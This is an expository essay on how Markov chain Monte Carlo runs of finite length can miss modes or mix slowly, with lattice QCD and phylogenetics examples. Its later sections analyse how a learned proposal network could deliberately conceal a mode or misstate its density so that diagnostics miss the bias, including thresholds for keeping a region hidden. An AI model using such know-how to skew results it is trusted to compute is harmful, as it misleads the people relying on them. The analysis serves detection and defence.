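# Finite-run blind spots of Markov chain Monte Carlo and what a biased learned proposal can conceal

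## What Markov chain Monte Carlo guarantees and where a neural network enters it

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is a family of algorithms for drawing samples from a probability distribution that is too complicated to sample from directly. The first, the Metropolis algorithm, dates from the early 1950s. Statisticians now use MCMC to fit models to data, physicists use it to simulate systems such as magnets and the strong nuclear force, and some proposed AI predictors would use it to average over candidate explanations. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also begun using trained neural networks to propose the sampler's next move.

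The *target*, written π, is the distribution the user wants to sample. Usually the user can compute its density only up to a constant. The density is π(x) = π_u(x)/Z, where π_u has a known formula but the normalising constant Z, the integral of π_u over all possible x, is too hard to compute. The user can therefore calculate the ratio of the densities at two points, but not the density at either one.

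Bayesian statistics is the standard case. An analyst has some unknown parameters θ, a prior density p(θ) that describes what was plausible before the data came in, and a likelihood p(data|θ), the probability of the data for given parameters. Bayes' theorem combines them into the posterior:

π(θ) = p(data|θ) p(θ) / Z, with Z = ∫ p(data|θ) p(θ) dθ

The numerator takes one evaluation of the model, but Z is an integral over every combination of parameter values, and a grid with ten points for each of fifty parameters would need 10^50 evaluations. The analyst mostly wants averages from the posterior, such as the mean of a parameter or the probability that it exceeds some threshold. Independent draws from π would give estimates of these averages with a typical error that shrinks like 1/√N for N draws (Roberts and Rosenthal 2004, *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms*), but the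 draws are difficult to get.

### The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm

A Markov chain is a sequence of random points in which the distribution of each point depends only on the point before it. MCMC builds a chain whose long-run distribution is π and uses the points the chain visits as correlated samples from π. The Metropolis-Hastings algorithm is a general method for building such a chain. It needs a *proposal* q(y|x), a rule that suggests a new point y when the chain is at x, and runs as follows.

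1. Start at some point x.
2. Draw a suggested point y from q(y|x).
3. Compute the acceptance probability α(x,y) = min(1, π(y)q(x|y) / (π(x)q(y|x))).
4. Move to y with probability α(x,y). Otherwise stay at x, and record x again as the next draw.
5. Return to step 2.

Since π appears in both the numerator and the denominator in step 3, Z cancels and the unnormalised formula is enough. The ratio π(y)/π(x) favours moves towards more probable points. The ratio q(x|y)/q(y|x) corrects for asymmetric proposals. If a proposal of y from x is ten times as likely as a proposal of x from y, the rule divides π(y)/π(x) by ten.

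The particular form of α is what preserves the target. For two different points x and y, the chain moves from x to y with density P(x→y) = q(y|x)α(x,y). Multiplying by π(x) and taking the factors inside the minimum gives

π(x)P(x→y) = min( π(x)q(y|x), π(y)q(x|y) )

Swapping x and y does not change the right-hand side, so π(x)P(x→y) = π(y)P(y→x). This equality is called *detailed balance*. If a very large number of chains are distributed according to π, then at each step as many go from x to y as from y to x, so the distribution stays the same. The formal proof integrates both sides over x, including the steps where the chain stays put, for which the equality is trivial. The left side becomes the density of chains at y after one step. The right side becomes π(y), because the total probability of going somewhere from y, including y itself, is 1. So if a chain's current point follows π, its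 next point does too.

Nothing in this argument required q to be any good.

### What happens in the limit

A Markov chain can preserve the target distribution without converging to it. Roberts and Rosenthal give an example with three equally probable states, in which the chain moves freely between states 1 and 2 while state 3 leads only to itself. This chain preserves the uniform distribution, but never reaches state 3 if it starts in state 1. In another of their examples, the chain cycles from 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1 forever, so its distribution at step n never converges.

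Two conditions rule these cases out. The chain must be *irreducible*, which here means that from any start it has a positive chance of eventually entering any region to which the target gives positive probability. It must also be *aperiodic*, meaning that it does not cycle through a set of regions in a fixed order. The result also uses the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If a chain has zero probability of having reached a region with half the target's mass, its distribution is at least 0.5 from the target.

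Roberts and Rosenthal show that if a chain is irreducible and aperiodic and preserves π, then from almost every starting point the total variation distance between the distribution of the n-th point and π goes to zero as n goes to infinity. The running average (1/n)Σf(Xᵢ) also converges as n goes to infinity, with probability one, to the average of f under π, provided that this average exists. This second result is the *ergodic theorem*, and chains that converge in this way are called ergodic.

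The conditions are easy to meet. *A Direct Route to Markov Chain Convergence via Asymptotic Equivalence* (Forré, 2026) gives a short proof that Metropolis-Hastings converges from every starting point if the proposal and target densities are strictly positive everywhere. Almost any proposal can be made to satisfy this by adding Gaussian noise of tiny variance, or by mixing in a proposal that covers the whole space and is used once in a million steps.

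Forré stresses that the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and that blurring restores convergence but not a usable rate, because the guaranteed chance of a long jump is then of the order of a Gaussian tail at that distance. He also gives an example of a chain with strictly positive transition density that converges from every starting point. Yet after any number of steps, there are starting points from which its distance to the target distribution is still arbitrarily close to 1, the maximum.

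A practitioner would like to know the *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the chain's distribution, wherever the chain starts, is within some small total variation distance of the target. In Forré's example it is infinite. One can bound it if, wherever the chain is, its next point has probability at least δ of being drawn from the same fixed distribution. The distance after n steps is then at most (1−δ)^n, a result that Roberts and Rosenthal trace back to the early probabilists. With δ = 0.01, 459 steps bring the distance below 0.01. For a realistic target, it is hard to prove that any useful value of δ holds.

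Without a bound, practitioners rely on conventions. They discard the first part of the run, the *burn-in*, hoping that the chain no longer depends on its starting point by then, and average over the rest. They also run *multiple chains*, preferably from scattered starting points, and compare them. Burn-in removes the influence of a bad start only if the chain has moved away from it, and multiple chains help only if at least one visits a region the others missed.

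### Proposals that step and proposals that jump

The classic proposals depend on the current point x. A random-walk proposal adds a small random displacement to x. A Langevin proposal also shifts x along the gradient of log π, toward higher density. Both make local moves, which work well when the target has a single peak.

Many targets have several *modes*, which are regions of high probability with low probability between them. Some modes arise from the model itself. For example, if a statistical model sorts data into unlabelled groups, swapping the names of two groups changes nothing, so the posterior contains a copy of itself for every relabelling. *MCMC Methods for Multi-modal Distributions* (Łatuszyński, Moores and Stumpf-Fétizon, 2025) explains why local moves fail on such targets. To cross from one mode to another, the chain must take many consecutive steps to lower probability, and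 the accept/reject step may reject any of them. Under a symmetric random walk, it also accepts every proposal to return to higher probability. The expected crossing time typically grows exponentially with the depth of the valley between the modes, and for many targets the valley deepens as the dimension rises. This pattern of long stays in one region and rare jumps to others is called *metastability*. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (Gabrié, 2026), a tutorial on the field, gives the example of protein folding. The folded state is the most stable one, but simulations with local moves practically never find it because they stay stuck in intermediate shapes.

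An *independent* proposal ignores the current point and draws y from a fixed distribution q(y). It can jump across any valley in one step if q puts enough probability on the far side, but q must resemble the whole target. The convergence rate depends on the largest value of π(x)/q(x), which Łatuszyński and colleagues write as w*. The spectral gap, which controls the geometric rate, equals 1/w*. Small mismatches compound as the dimension grows. For a standard normal target and a normal proposal whose variance is 10% too large in every direction, w* is 1.1^50, or about 117, in 100 dimensions, which is tolerable. In 1,000 dimensions it exceeds 10^20.

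*Importance sampling* uses the same ratio without a chain. One draws N independent points from q, gives each the *importance weight* w(x) = π(x)/q(x), divides the weights by their sum (so that Z again drops out), and takes the weighted average of f. The more q underrepresents a point relative to π, the more weight that point gets. If q covers the target, the estimate converges to the correct value as N grows. Its precision at finite N depends on how even the weights are, and they are all equal when q equals π.

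### Neural networks as proposals

Simple independent proposals such as Gaussians are too crude for most high-dimensional targets. A neural network can replace them if drawing from it takes little compute and if one can calculate its exact density q(y) at any point y, since the acceptance formula includes q(y). Autoregressive models and normalizing flows were the first to meet both requirements. An *autoregressive model* generates the coordinates of a point one at a time, each from a distribution that depends on the coordinates already drawn, and the density of the point is the product of these conditional densities. A *normalizing flow* draws a point z from a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and passes it through a learned invertible map T. The density of the result is the density of z multiplied by the Jacobian determinant of the inverse map, which accounts for how much T stretches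 or squeezes space at that point.

Albergo, Kanwar and Shanahan (2019) made an early test of the idea in *Flow-based generative models for Markov chain Monte Carlo in lattice field theory*. They sampled from the distribution of a simple quantum field on two-dimensional grids of 6 to 14 sites a side. They trained flows until the accept/reject step accepted 50 or 70 per cent of proposals, then compared the chains with a local Metropolis sampler and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a popular method that follows the gradient. All three gave the same physical results within statistical error on a million configurations. The number of steps between effectively independent draws did not measurably grow with grid size for the flows, but for the two older methods it grew as a power of the grid size, with exponents of roughly 0.3 to 2 depending on the quantity measured. Training each model took one to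 two GPU-weeks.

Albergo and colleagues tested only settings in which the field's distribution does not split into two mirror-image modes, and they left open whether flows could be trained where it does. Gabrié describes a later systematic study of the same theory in which acceptance fell steadily as the grid grew, despite better architectures and an extensive search over training settings.

How the network is trained affects which modes it covers. Albergo and colleagues minimised the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that averages log(q/π) over the network's own draws, so a mode the network never draws from contributes no terms to the average. Neklyudov, Egorov and Vetrov (2018), in *Metropolis-Hastings View on Variational Inference and Adversarial Training*, call this objective mode-seeking and train for acceptance rate instead. On a mixture of six Gaussians, a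 thousand steps with their proposal were equivalent to about 510 independent draws, against 12 for a proposal trained on the reverse divergence. However, their method needs samples from the target and takes them from a chain that uses the current network as its proposal, so any mode that chain has not reached is also missing from the training data.

Networks can also generate proposals that depend on the current point. In *A Neural Network MCMC Sampler That Maximizes Proposal Entropy*, Li, Sommer and Chen (2020) use a flow to generate the displacement from x to y, and they train it to make proposals that are widely spread as well as likely to be accepted. They encourage spread because a network trained on acceptance alone can learn to propose points almost identical to the current one, so that nearly every proposal is accepted but the chain barely moves.

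Through all of these designs the accept/reject step stays in place, and its guarantee does not depend on how well the network has learned. *Machine Learning and Variational Algorithms for Lattice Field Theory* (2021) puts it in a phrase: exactness is "decoupled from the quality of approximation". Better training lowers the rejection rate and leaves correctness alone. Some designers still prefer not to lean on the network even for irreducibility. The sampler in *Learned proposals in trans-dimensional inference are optimal at equilibrium, not during assembly* (2026), built for problems where the number of unknowns is itself unknown, retrains its flow every 100 iterations and mixes it with the prior at a weight of 0.15, so that every region the prior allows stays within reach. (Retraining on the chain's own history brings a further complication, because the theorems above assume a fixed proposal,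 and one that never stops adapting needs extra conditions.)

The convergence guarantee holds in the limit for almost any proposal, even a very bad one. Consider a target with two well-separated modes, A and B, each with half of the probability. A network has learned the shape of each mode exactly, but it proposes points in B only with some small probability ε. Four chains start in A and run for ten thousand steps each. Every condition for convergence is met because ε is above zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the finite runs represent the target accurately, whether ε is small because of poor training or because someone wanted to keep the sampler out of B.

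## Deciding what a run of finite length can support

Before looking at any output, a user can estimate how long a run needs to be. The estimate depends on how quickly the effect of the chain's starting point fades. For a reversible chain (one that satisfies detailed balance), a single number governs this rate.

### Spectral gap and relaxation time

Suppose that the chain has finitely many states, so that a matrix of transition probabilities describes it completely. If the chain is reversible, the eigenvalues of this matrix are real. The largest is 1 and belongs to the target itself. The others, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, are smaller. Schaefer, Sommer and Virotta (2010), in *Critical slowing down and error analysis in lattice QCD simulations*, write out what they do to any measured quantity F. At equilibrium, the covariance between two values of F taken t steps apart is

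Γ_F(t) = λ₁ᵗ η₁(F)² + λ₂ᵗ η₂(F)² + …

Each term corresponds to one pattern of departure from the target, and that pattern shrinks by the factor λₙ at every step. The coefficient ηₙ(F) measures how strongly F responds to the pattern. The *spectral gap* is 1 − λ₁, and its reciprocal, the *relaxation time*, is roughly the number of steps the slowest pattern takes to shrink by a factor of e. (An eigenvalue near −1 can also delay convergence by causing oscillation, but this is easy to fix by letting the chain stay put half the time.) A run needs to last many relaxation times before its averages are reliable for every F.

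### Conductance

Nobody can compute λ₁ for a realistic target, but it has a geometric counterpart. Take any region A with π(A) ≤ 1/2. The flow out of A is the probability that a chain at equilibrium is in A now and outside it at the next step. Dividing the flow by π(A) gives Φ(A), the chance per step that a chain in A leaves. The *conductance* Φ is the smallest value of Φ(A) over all such regions, and for reversible chains

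Φ²/2 ≤ gap ≤ 2Φ.

Łatuszyński and colleagues normalise the flow slightly differently, dividing it by π(A)π(Aᶜ), where Aᶜ is everything outside A. Their bounds are κ²/8 and κ.

The upper bound explains why one bottleneck limits the speed of the whole chain. Let F be 1 inside A and 0 outside. The correlation between F now and F one step later is 1 − flow/(π(A)π(Aᶜ)), which is at least 1 − 2Φ(A). Since λ₁ is the largest one-step correlation that any function can have, the gap is at most 2Φ(A), however freely the chain moves elsewhere. If the target has two equal modes and the chain switches between them with probability p per step, Φ is p and the gap is 2p.

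The lower bound allows a chain's relaxation time to be as long as roughly the square of the time its worst bottleneck suggests. A random walk along a line of 100 equally probable states leaves its left half with probability 0.01 per step, but its relaxation time is about 2,000 steps because it must diffuse along the line.

Finding one bad cut is enough to prove that a chain is slow, but proving that it is fast requires bounding every possible cut.

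### Metastability and the height of the barrier

For local moves, the bad cut usually runs through the valley between two modes. Physicists and chemists have studied the same problem for a particle in a potential V that drifts downhill while random noise pushes it about:

dx = −∇V(x) dt + √(2T) dW

Here T is the temperature and W is Brownian motion. The particle's long-run density is proportional to exp(−V/T), so with V = −log π_u and T = 1 it samples the target. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews what mathematicians have proved about the mean time τ that the particle takes to get from the bottom of one well, x*, to another. If z* is the lowest pass between them, then

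τ ≈ C exp( [V(z*) − V(x*)] / T ).

This is Arrhenius' law. The Eyring-Kramers law gives the constant, which in one dimension is C = 2π/√(V″(x*)|V″(z*)|). In more dimensions, a broader pass shortens the wait. Both laws hold when the barrier is high compared with T. The Eyring-Kramers law was not fully proved in several dimensions until 2004.

With V = −log π_u, the exponential is the density at the peak divided by the density at the pass. If the density is a million times lower at the pass than at the peak, the wait is on the order of a million units of time.

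Berglund also gives the distribution of the exit time, which is approximately exponential when the barrier is high. The particle makes repeated, nearly independent attempts to leave, each with the same small chance of success however long it has already been in the well. A run one tenth as long as the mean exit time therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no exit. Meanwhile the particle settles into the well where it started as if there were no other, which is the simplest form of metastability.

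### A worked example with no network

In an equally weighted mixture of two normals with variance 1, centred at −a and +a, the density midway between the peaks is about 2exp(−a²/2) times the density at a peak. This ratio is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ at a = 5, the target of the two-mode example, and 4 × 10⁻²² at a = 10. The crudest estimate of the crossing time is the reciprocal of this ratio, about 10⁵ steps in the first case and 3 × 10²¹ in the second.

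The size of the proposed steps also matters. For a random-walk proposal with normally distributed steps, the expected number of steps before the chain leaves its starting mode is the mass on one side of the midpoint divided by the flow across it, which can be integrated numerically. The figures below are order-of-magnitude estimates. They don't correct for chains that cross and come straight back, so a lasting move takes somewhat longer.

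| Standard deviation of the step | Steps to cross, a = 5 | Steps to cross, a = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10⁶ | 3 × 10²¹ |
| 1 | 10⁵ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 2.4 | 7 × 10² | 7 × 10⁹ |

At a million steps a second, 3 × 10¹⁸ steps would take about 90,000 years. Larger steps help a great deal because they can jump over the bottom of the valley, but this works mainly in low dimensions. Łatuszyński and colleagues explain that a random walk in d dimensions has to shrink its steps in proportion to 1/√d, or it rejects almost every proposal. For a standard normal in 100 dimensions, the best step is about 0.24 in each coordinate, smaller than any in the table.

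Łatuszyński and colleagues show that a local sampler without detailed balance would do no better. They use a theorem of Kac, which implies that the mean time between visits to a region is one over its probability. The strip between −0.5 and +0.5 has probability 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ when a = 5, so any chain that preserves this target returns to the strip only once in about 300,000 steps on average. A chain whose steps are too short to jump the strip must pass through it to change modes.

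If a random walk of step size 1 replaces the network in the two-mode example, and the four chains of 10,000 steps still all start in A, the expected number of crossings across all 40,000 steps is about 0.3. The chance that no chain leaves A is therefore about 74 per cent.

If no chain leaves A, the user can rule out an escape probability above 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ per step with 95 per cent confidence. This does not limit the mass of B, which could be a billionth of the target or nearly all of it. By detailed balance, π(B)/π(A) equals the rate of crossing from A to B divided by the rate of crossing back, and a run that never enters B gives no information about the second rate.

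### Three failures with different remedies

B is a *missed mode* if no draw in the run has reached it. The run then gives a mean near −5 and a variance near 1, whereas the true values are 0 and 26. The usual error estimate covers only fluctuations within A.

*Slow mixing between known modes* means that the chains have visited both modes but crossed between them too few times to estimate their relative weights. If the chain switches with probability p per step, the fraction of a run of N steps spent in B has a standard error of about 1/(2√(pN)), where pN is the expected number of crossings. If the true fraction is 0.5, four crossings give a standard error of 0.25. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about a hundred crossings, or some 13 million steps at a = 5 and step size 1. The user at least knows that both modes exist and can count the crossings.

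*Slow drift within one mode* occurs when the steps are too small for the width of the mode, whether or not there are valleys to cross. A random walk with steps of 0.01 has a relaxation time of about 20,000 steps on a single normal with variance 1, twice the length of each chain in the example. The relaxation time grows as the square of the ratio of the mode's width to the step size, rather than exponentially, and better tuning usually fixes the problem. But tuning for one mode can cause drift in another. Łatuszyński and colleagues give a formula for the slowdown when the proposal has the wrong shape. In 50 dimensions, if one direction is a hundred times wider than the proposal assumes and the others match, the formula gives a factor of about 23. Its assumptions do not strictly hold for multimodal targets, so this factor is a guide to the size of the slowdown.

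Geyer's *Introduction to MCMC* calls the first failure *pseudo-convergence*. When moving between parts of the space takes much longer than the run, the chain appears to have converged, but it has settled into the target distribution restricted to the part where it started. Geyer prefers this term to "multimodality" because shallow valleys between modes do no harm, and because some of the worst cases occur in discrete spaces where it is unclear what a mode would be.

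Geyer scorns the common remedy of many short runs from different starting points, because a user who knows only the sampler's output cannot ensure that one starts in each part of the space. He adds that people who have used MCMC on complicated problems report samplers that seemed to have converged but, after weeks of running, found a new region that radically changed the results. His preference for one long run makes little difference when there is a single barrier, since four chains of 10,000 steps started in A have the same chance of at least one escape as one chain of 40,000. It matters more when the chain has to pass through several intermediate regions on the way, because each short run has to start again from A.

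### Phylogenetic trees

Biologists use MCMC to infer how species are related. Each state of the chain is a tree with the species at its leaves. The data are N characters, such as positions in an aligned DNA sequence. *Phylogenetic MCMC Algorithms Are Misleading on Mixtures of Trees* (Mossel and Vigoda, 2005) analyses the case where half of the characters come from one tree and half from another, as can happen when genes have different histories.

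The full proof is in Mossel and Vigoda (2006), *Limitations of Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian Inference of phylogeny*. They took two trees on five species, with small mutation probabilities on every edge. The chains move by standard rearrangements, such as swapping subtrees around an inner edge or cutting off a subtree and reattaching it elsewhere, and a Metropolis rule accepts or rejects each new tree. They proved that, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially in N, the mixing time is at least a constant times exp(cN) for some c > 0.

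Five species have only 15 possible unrooted trees, but a chain can still have trouble moving between the two that generated the data. These two trees fit the data better than any other, and no single rearrangement turns one into the other, so the chain must pass through trees that fit worse. The probability of the data under a tree is a product over characters, so the disadvantage of these intermediate trees compounds with each new character. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if an intermediate tree loses 0.02 in log-probability per character, it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ times as probable as the good trees after 1,000 characters.

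Mossel and Vigoda write that plots of the likelihood during these runs "deceivingly suggest" rapid convergence to a unique tree. *Phylogeny of Mixture Models* later extended the slow-convergence result to mixtures whose two components share a tree shape and differ only in their mutation rates.

*Comment on "Phylogenetic MCMC Algorithms Are Misleading on Mixtures of Trees"* (2006) objected that the conditions were artificial, that standard diagnostics would detect the problem in real data, and that the solution was to correct the model, which assumes one tree when there are two. The objection has some merit because the theorem gives no value for c, so nobody can calculate a number of iterations from it for a real data set, and because Mossel and Vigoda left open whether it extends to most mixtures on larger trees.

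However, the underlying problem does not depend on their construction. Whidden and Matsen (2015), in *Quantifying MCMC Exploration of Phylogenetic Tree Space*, also call the mixture contrived, but when they mapped samples from real data sets, they found that multiple peaks were common, even with relatively few species. They also found that comparing two runs, the usual practice, was not enough to estimate the error properly.

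### Frozen topological charge

Lattice QCD simulates the strong nuclear force on a grid of points in space and time. Each configuration of the field has a *topological charge*, a number that roughly counts how many times the field twists. As the grid gets finer, small changes to the field are less likely to alter this number, so the chain stays at the same charge for longer.

Schaefer and colleagues measured the effect in a simplified version of the theory without dynamic quarks. They refined the grid while keeping the box at 2.2 femtometres a side, and ran variants of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with acceptance rates above 90 per cent. They computed integrated autocorrelation times for the squared charge and for the smeared plaquette, a smoothed local average of the field. These times are proportional to the number of steps between effectively independent measurements. The times below are in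 units of simulation time, adjusted for the fraction of the field updated in each move.

| Grid spacing (femtometres) | Squared topological charge | Smeared plaquette |
|---|---|---|
| 0.140 | 5.9 ± 0.5 | 30 ± 5 |
| 0.093 | 48 ± 11 | 57 ± 13 |
| 0.070 | 178 ± 54 | 42 ± 7 |
| 0.047 | 2,453 ± 959 | 55 ± 5 |

The autocorrelation time of the squared charge grew about 400-fold, roughly as the fifth power of the inverse grid spacing, while the plaquette's nearly doubled. On the finest grid, a run of 2,500 units would contain about 45 autocorrelation times of the plaquette but only one of the squared charge, so the run would look long enough to a physicist who recorded only the plaquette.

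The sum of eigenvalue terms explains the difference. In principle, every measured quantity shares the same slow patterns, but the plaquette has a small coefficient for the slowest one. Even a small coefficient can matter. For the mass of one meson, the autocorrelation fell to 0.2 within six units, but the slow pattern's long tail contributed about half of the total autocorrelation time.

Schaefer and colleagues warn that autocorrelations much longer than a run can't be detected from that run. They estimate the slowest autocorrelation time on coarser grids, where long runs are practical, extrapolate it to the fine grid, and add its possible contribution to the error bars. They tested this correction by cutting one very long run into pieces, each about ten times as long as the slowest autocorrelation time. The standard method typically underestimated the error in these pieces, quite often by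 a factor of two, while the corrected estimate was close to the true error or somewhat above it.

The extrapolation assumes that nothing slower appears on the way, so Schaefer and colleagues recommend moving towards the difficult regime in small steps while monitoring many quantities. Results for one target also may not hold for a similar one. When they included two kinds of quark at a matched grid spacing, the autocorrelation time of the squared charge fell from about 137 to about 10, and they could not explain the drop theoretically. But *Topological susceptibility and the sampling of field space in N_f=2 lattice QCD* (2014) still lists the freezing of the charge on fine grids as a problem for simulations that include these quarks.

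### When theory gives a usable bound

Mathematicians can bound the required run length in advance for *log-concave* targets, those whose log density never curves upwards. Such a target cannot have separated modes, and any cut that divides it into two large parts must pass through a region of substantial probability. A standard normal cut in half has density 0.4 at the cut, compared with 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ midway between the two normals at ±5.

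If the log-density also curves downwards at a rate bounded above and below, random-walk and Langevin samplers have explicit bounds on the number of steps they need. These bounds grow polynomially with the dimension and with the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature. Their constants can be pessimistic, but the bounds rule out exponential growth in the number of steps. Logistic regression with a normal prior meets this condition, but mixture models and Bayesian neural networks generally do not. The user has to verify log-concavity from the density's formula, because draws from a single mode of a multimodal target can look log-concave.

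General theorems also exist outside this class. Roberts and Rosenthal survey one approach that combines two conditions. A *drift* condition requires the chain to move back, on average, towards some central set whenever it is outside. A *minorisation* condition requires a minimum chance δ of a draw from a common distribution, as in the (1−δ)^n bound, but only from points in the central set and possibly after several steps. If this set contains two separated modes, chains started from either must be able to reach the same region, so with local moves either δ is exponentially small or the number of steps is exponentially large. The bound is then correct but too large to be useful. Geyer judges that none of the convergence theory gives useful information for most applications.

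Without a bound, the user can still do the calculation for the barriers they know about. Symmetries such as the relabelling of groups can reveal some barriers, and running the optimiser from many starting points may reveal others. For each pair of modes found, the density at the lowest known pass between them gives a rough crossing time for local moves. If this time far exceeds the computing budget, the run only supports conclusions about the target restricted to the modes it has visited. A learned independent proposal can jump across the barrier, but the run length needed then depends on how badly the network underestimates some part of the target, which the user usually cannot bound either.

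## Working out what the proposal network can change

The guarantee for Metropolis-Hastings assumes that each proposed point is drawn from q, that the acceptance formula uses the density of that same q, that q stays fixed during the run, and that the user keeps all the draws. A network can break each of these assumptions. For the user, the resulting failures differ mainly in whether a longer run would repair them.

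| What the network controls | What can go wrong | Does a longer run help? |
|---|---|---|
| Where it proposes points | The run reaches some regions late or never | Yes, but the necessary run may be impossibly long |
| The density it outputs for each point | The chain converges to the wrong distribution | No |
| Its own updates during the run | The chain may not converge to the target | Only under extra conditions |
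| The random numbers it uses | The averages may be biased | No |
| Which draws the user sees | The selected draws do not follow the target | No, because a larger pool gives more choice |

### A fixed network that outputs its true density

If the network stays fixed and outputs the true density of its proposals, detailed balance holds and the chain preserves π, so the network can change only how fast the chain converges. For an independent proposal, the speed depends on the weight w(x) = π(x)/q(x). Mengersen and Tweedie (1996), in *Rates of Convergence of the Hastings and Metropolis Algorithms*, proved that if w never exceeds a finite value w*, the total variation distance after n steps is at most (1 − 1/w*)ⁿ from every starting point. If w has no upper limit, the chain does not converge at a geometric rate.

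The bound follows from the chain's transition density. A chain at x moves to y with density q(y)min(1, w(y)/w(x)). If the minimum is 1, this density is q(y) = π(y)/w(y). Otherwise it is q(y)w(y)/w(x) = π(y)/w(x). Both are at least π(y)/w*. So wherever the chain is, its next point has probability at least 1/w* of being a fresh draw from the target, and the earlier (1 − δ)ⁿ bound applies with δ = 1/w*.

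Wang (2020) showed in *Exact Convergence Analysis of the Independent Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms* that, for continuous densities, the bound is exact from the worst starting point, where w is largest. A chain there accepts a proposal y with probability w(y)/w*, so it moves to y with density π(y)/w*. Each step from that point therefore gives an exact draw from the target with probability 1/w* and otherwise leaves the chain where it is. The chain's distance from the target after n steps is the probability that it has not yet moved. Wang also showed that, under certain conditions, all other starting points share the same rate, so a well-chosen start doesn't improve the rate.

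The weight is largest where the network most underestimates the target. Mengersen and Tweedie warn that chains tend to "stick" there and that seemingly sensible proposals cause this. In their example, the target is a normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proposal is the same normal shifted to mean 1. The weight is exp(½ − x), which grows without limit as x decreases. Only about one proposal in 3.5 million falls below −4, but a chain that gets there stays at the same point for at least 90 steps on average. A proposal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 avoids this problem because its weight never exceeds 2, so the distance at least halves at every step.

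When the weight is unbounded, the chain may still converge at a slower, polynomial rate. Deligiannidis, Jacob and colleagues (2024) proved in *On importance sampling and independent Metropolis–Hastings with an unbounded weight function* that if the average of wᵖ under q is finite for some p above 1, the distance after t steps shrinks like t^−(p−1). If the target is a standard normal and the proposal is a normal with the same mean but variance 0.5, the average is finite only for p below 2, so the guaranteed rate is slightly slower than 1/t. Reducing the guaranteed distance tenfold then takes more than ten times as many steps. With a bounded weight, the same reduction takes a fixed number of extra steps, about 2.3 times w* when w* is large.

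Even a bounded weight does not guarantee a practical run length, because w* can be enormous. Neklyudov and colleagues note that a flow starting from a Gaussian gives every point a positive density, which is enough for convergence in the limit. But Hackett, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Flow-based sampling for multimodal distributions in lattice field theory* that this density can be arbitrarily small in some regions, so the network hardly ever proposes points there.

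### The two-mode example, step by step

In the two-mode example, the network is exact within each mode but proposes B only with probability ε. The weight is therefore 1/(2(1 − ε)), or about ½, throughout A, and 1/(2ε) throughout B.

A chain in A proposes B with probability ε and always accepts, because the weight in B is higher. A chain in B proposes A with probability 1 − ε and accepts with probability w(A)/w(B) = ε/(1 − ε). The chain therefore switches modes with probability ε per step in either direction, and its spectral gap is 2ε, which equals 1/w*.

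B gets its correct share in the long run because the chain's visits to B are rare but long. A visit lasts 1/ε steps on average. During this time the network keeps proposing points in A, and the accept/reject step rejects nearly all of them. The chain moves to a new point within B only when the network proposes B again, which also has probability ε at each step. A visit therefore contains two distinct points on average, each repeated about 1/(2ε) times.

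The table gives the results for four chains of 10,000 steps, all started in A. The average stay assumes that the run does not end first.

| ε | Chance that no chain reaches B | Average stay in B (steps) | Expected share of all draws in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 1,000 | 47.5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.02 | 10,000 | 28% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.67 | 100,000 | 5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.96 | 1,000,000 | 0.5% |

At ε = 10⁻⁶, the probability that all 40,000 proposals miss B is exp(−0.04) ≈ 0.96. The user then gets 40,000 good draws from A and none from B. By Wang's formula, bringing the worst-case distance below 0.01 would take about 2.3 million steps.

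At ε = 10⁻⁴, the network proposes B about four times across the four chains. Some of these proposals come while a chain is already in B, so there are about three separate visits. Each would last about 10,000 steps, the length of a whole chain, so a visit usually continues until the run ends. The user sees one or more chains freeze at a single point. Hackett and colleagues describe the same pattern in flow-based samplers, where a rare proposal from an underweighted region causes a long streak of rejections. They argue that if such an event can happen, the run is too short for any of its estimates to be trustworthy.

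A run that starts in A and makes N draws in total misses B with probability (1 − ε)^N, or about exp(−Nε). For B to stay hidden with 95 per cent probability, ε must be below about 0.05/N, which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ here. If ε is near 1/N or higher, the run usually finds B. The concealment threshold is inversely proportional to N, so ten times as many draws lower it only tenfold. A network could just as well have an ε of 10⁻³⁰, in which case no feasible run would find B.

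As with the random walk, the fact that a run never visits B does not bound B's mass, as long as the network underweights B and the chain therefore accepts every proposed move into it.

A similar result holds for networks whose proposals depend on the current point. If the network proposes to leave A with probability at most ε from any point in A, the chain leaves A with probability at most ε per step, because the accept/reject step cannot create proposals. The chance of missing B is therefore at least (1 − ε)^N.

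### A network that outputs the wrong density

The calculations so far rely on the network drawing from the same distribution whose density it outputs. Suppose instead that it draws from q′ but outputs the density q. The sampler computes the weight as w = π/q, and an independent chain moves from x to y with density q′(y)min(1, w(y)/w(x)). Multiplying this by q′(x)w(x) gives

q′(x)w(x) · q′(y)min(1, w(y)/w(x)) = q′(x)q′(y)min(w(x), w(y)).

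Swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged. The chain therefore satisfies detailed balance, but for a distribution proportional to q′(x)w(x), which is

π(x) · q′(x)/q(x).

If this has a finite total, the chain converges to it under the usual conditions. When q′ = q, it reduces to π.

In the two-mode example, suppose the network outputs the target's density, half A and half B, but draws from B only one time in ten. The computed weight is the same everywhere, so the sampler accepts every proposal. The draws are independent, and all four chains visit both modes many times, but they all give B 10 per cent of the mass instead of the correct 50. A longer run estimates the 10 per cent more precisely. This is weight misallocation rather than support loss, and it does not require a tiny ε.

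The formula also covers a network that draws from both modes equally but overstates its density in B. If it overstates the density a thousandfold, the odds of B fall from 1:1 to 1:1,000, because the sampler treats each proposal in B as a thousand times more common than it is. Switching to importance sampling doesn't help, because the average of a function f over draws from q′, weighted by π/q, converges to f's average under the same wrong distribution.

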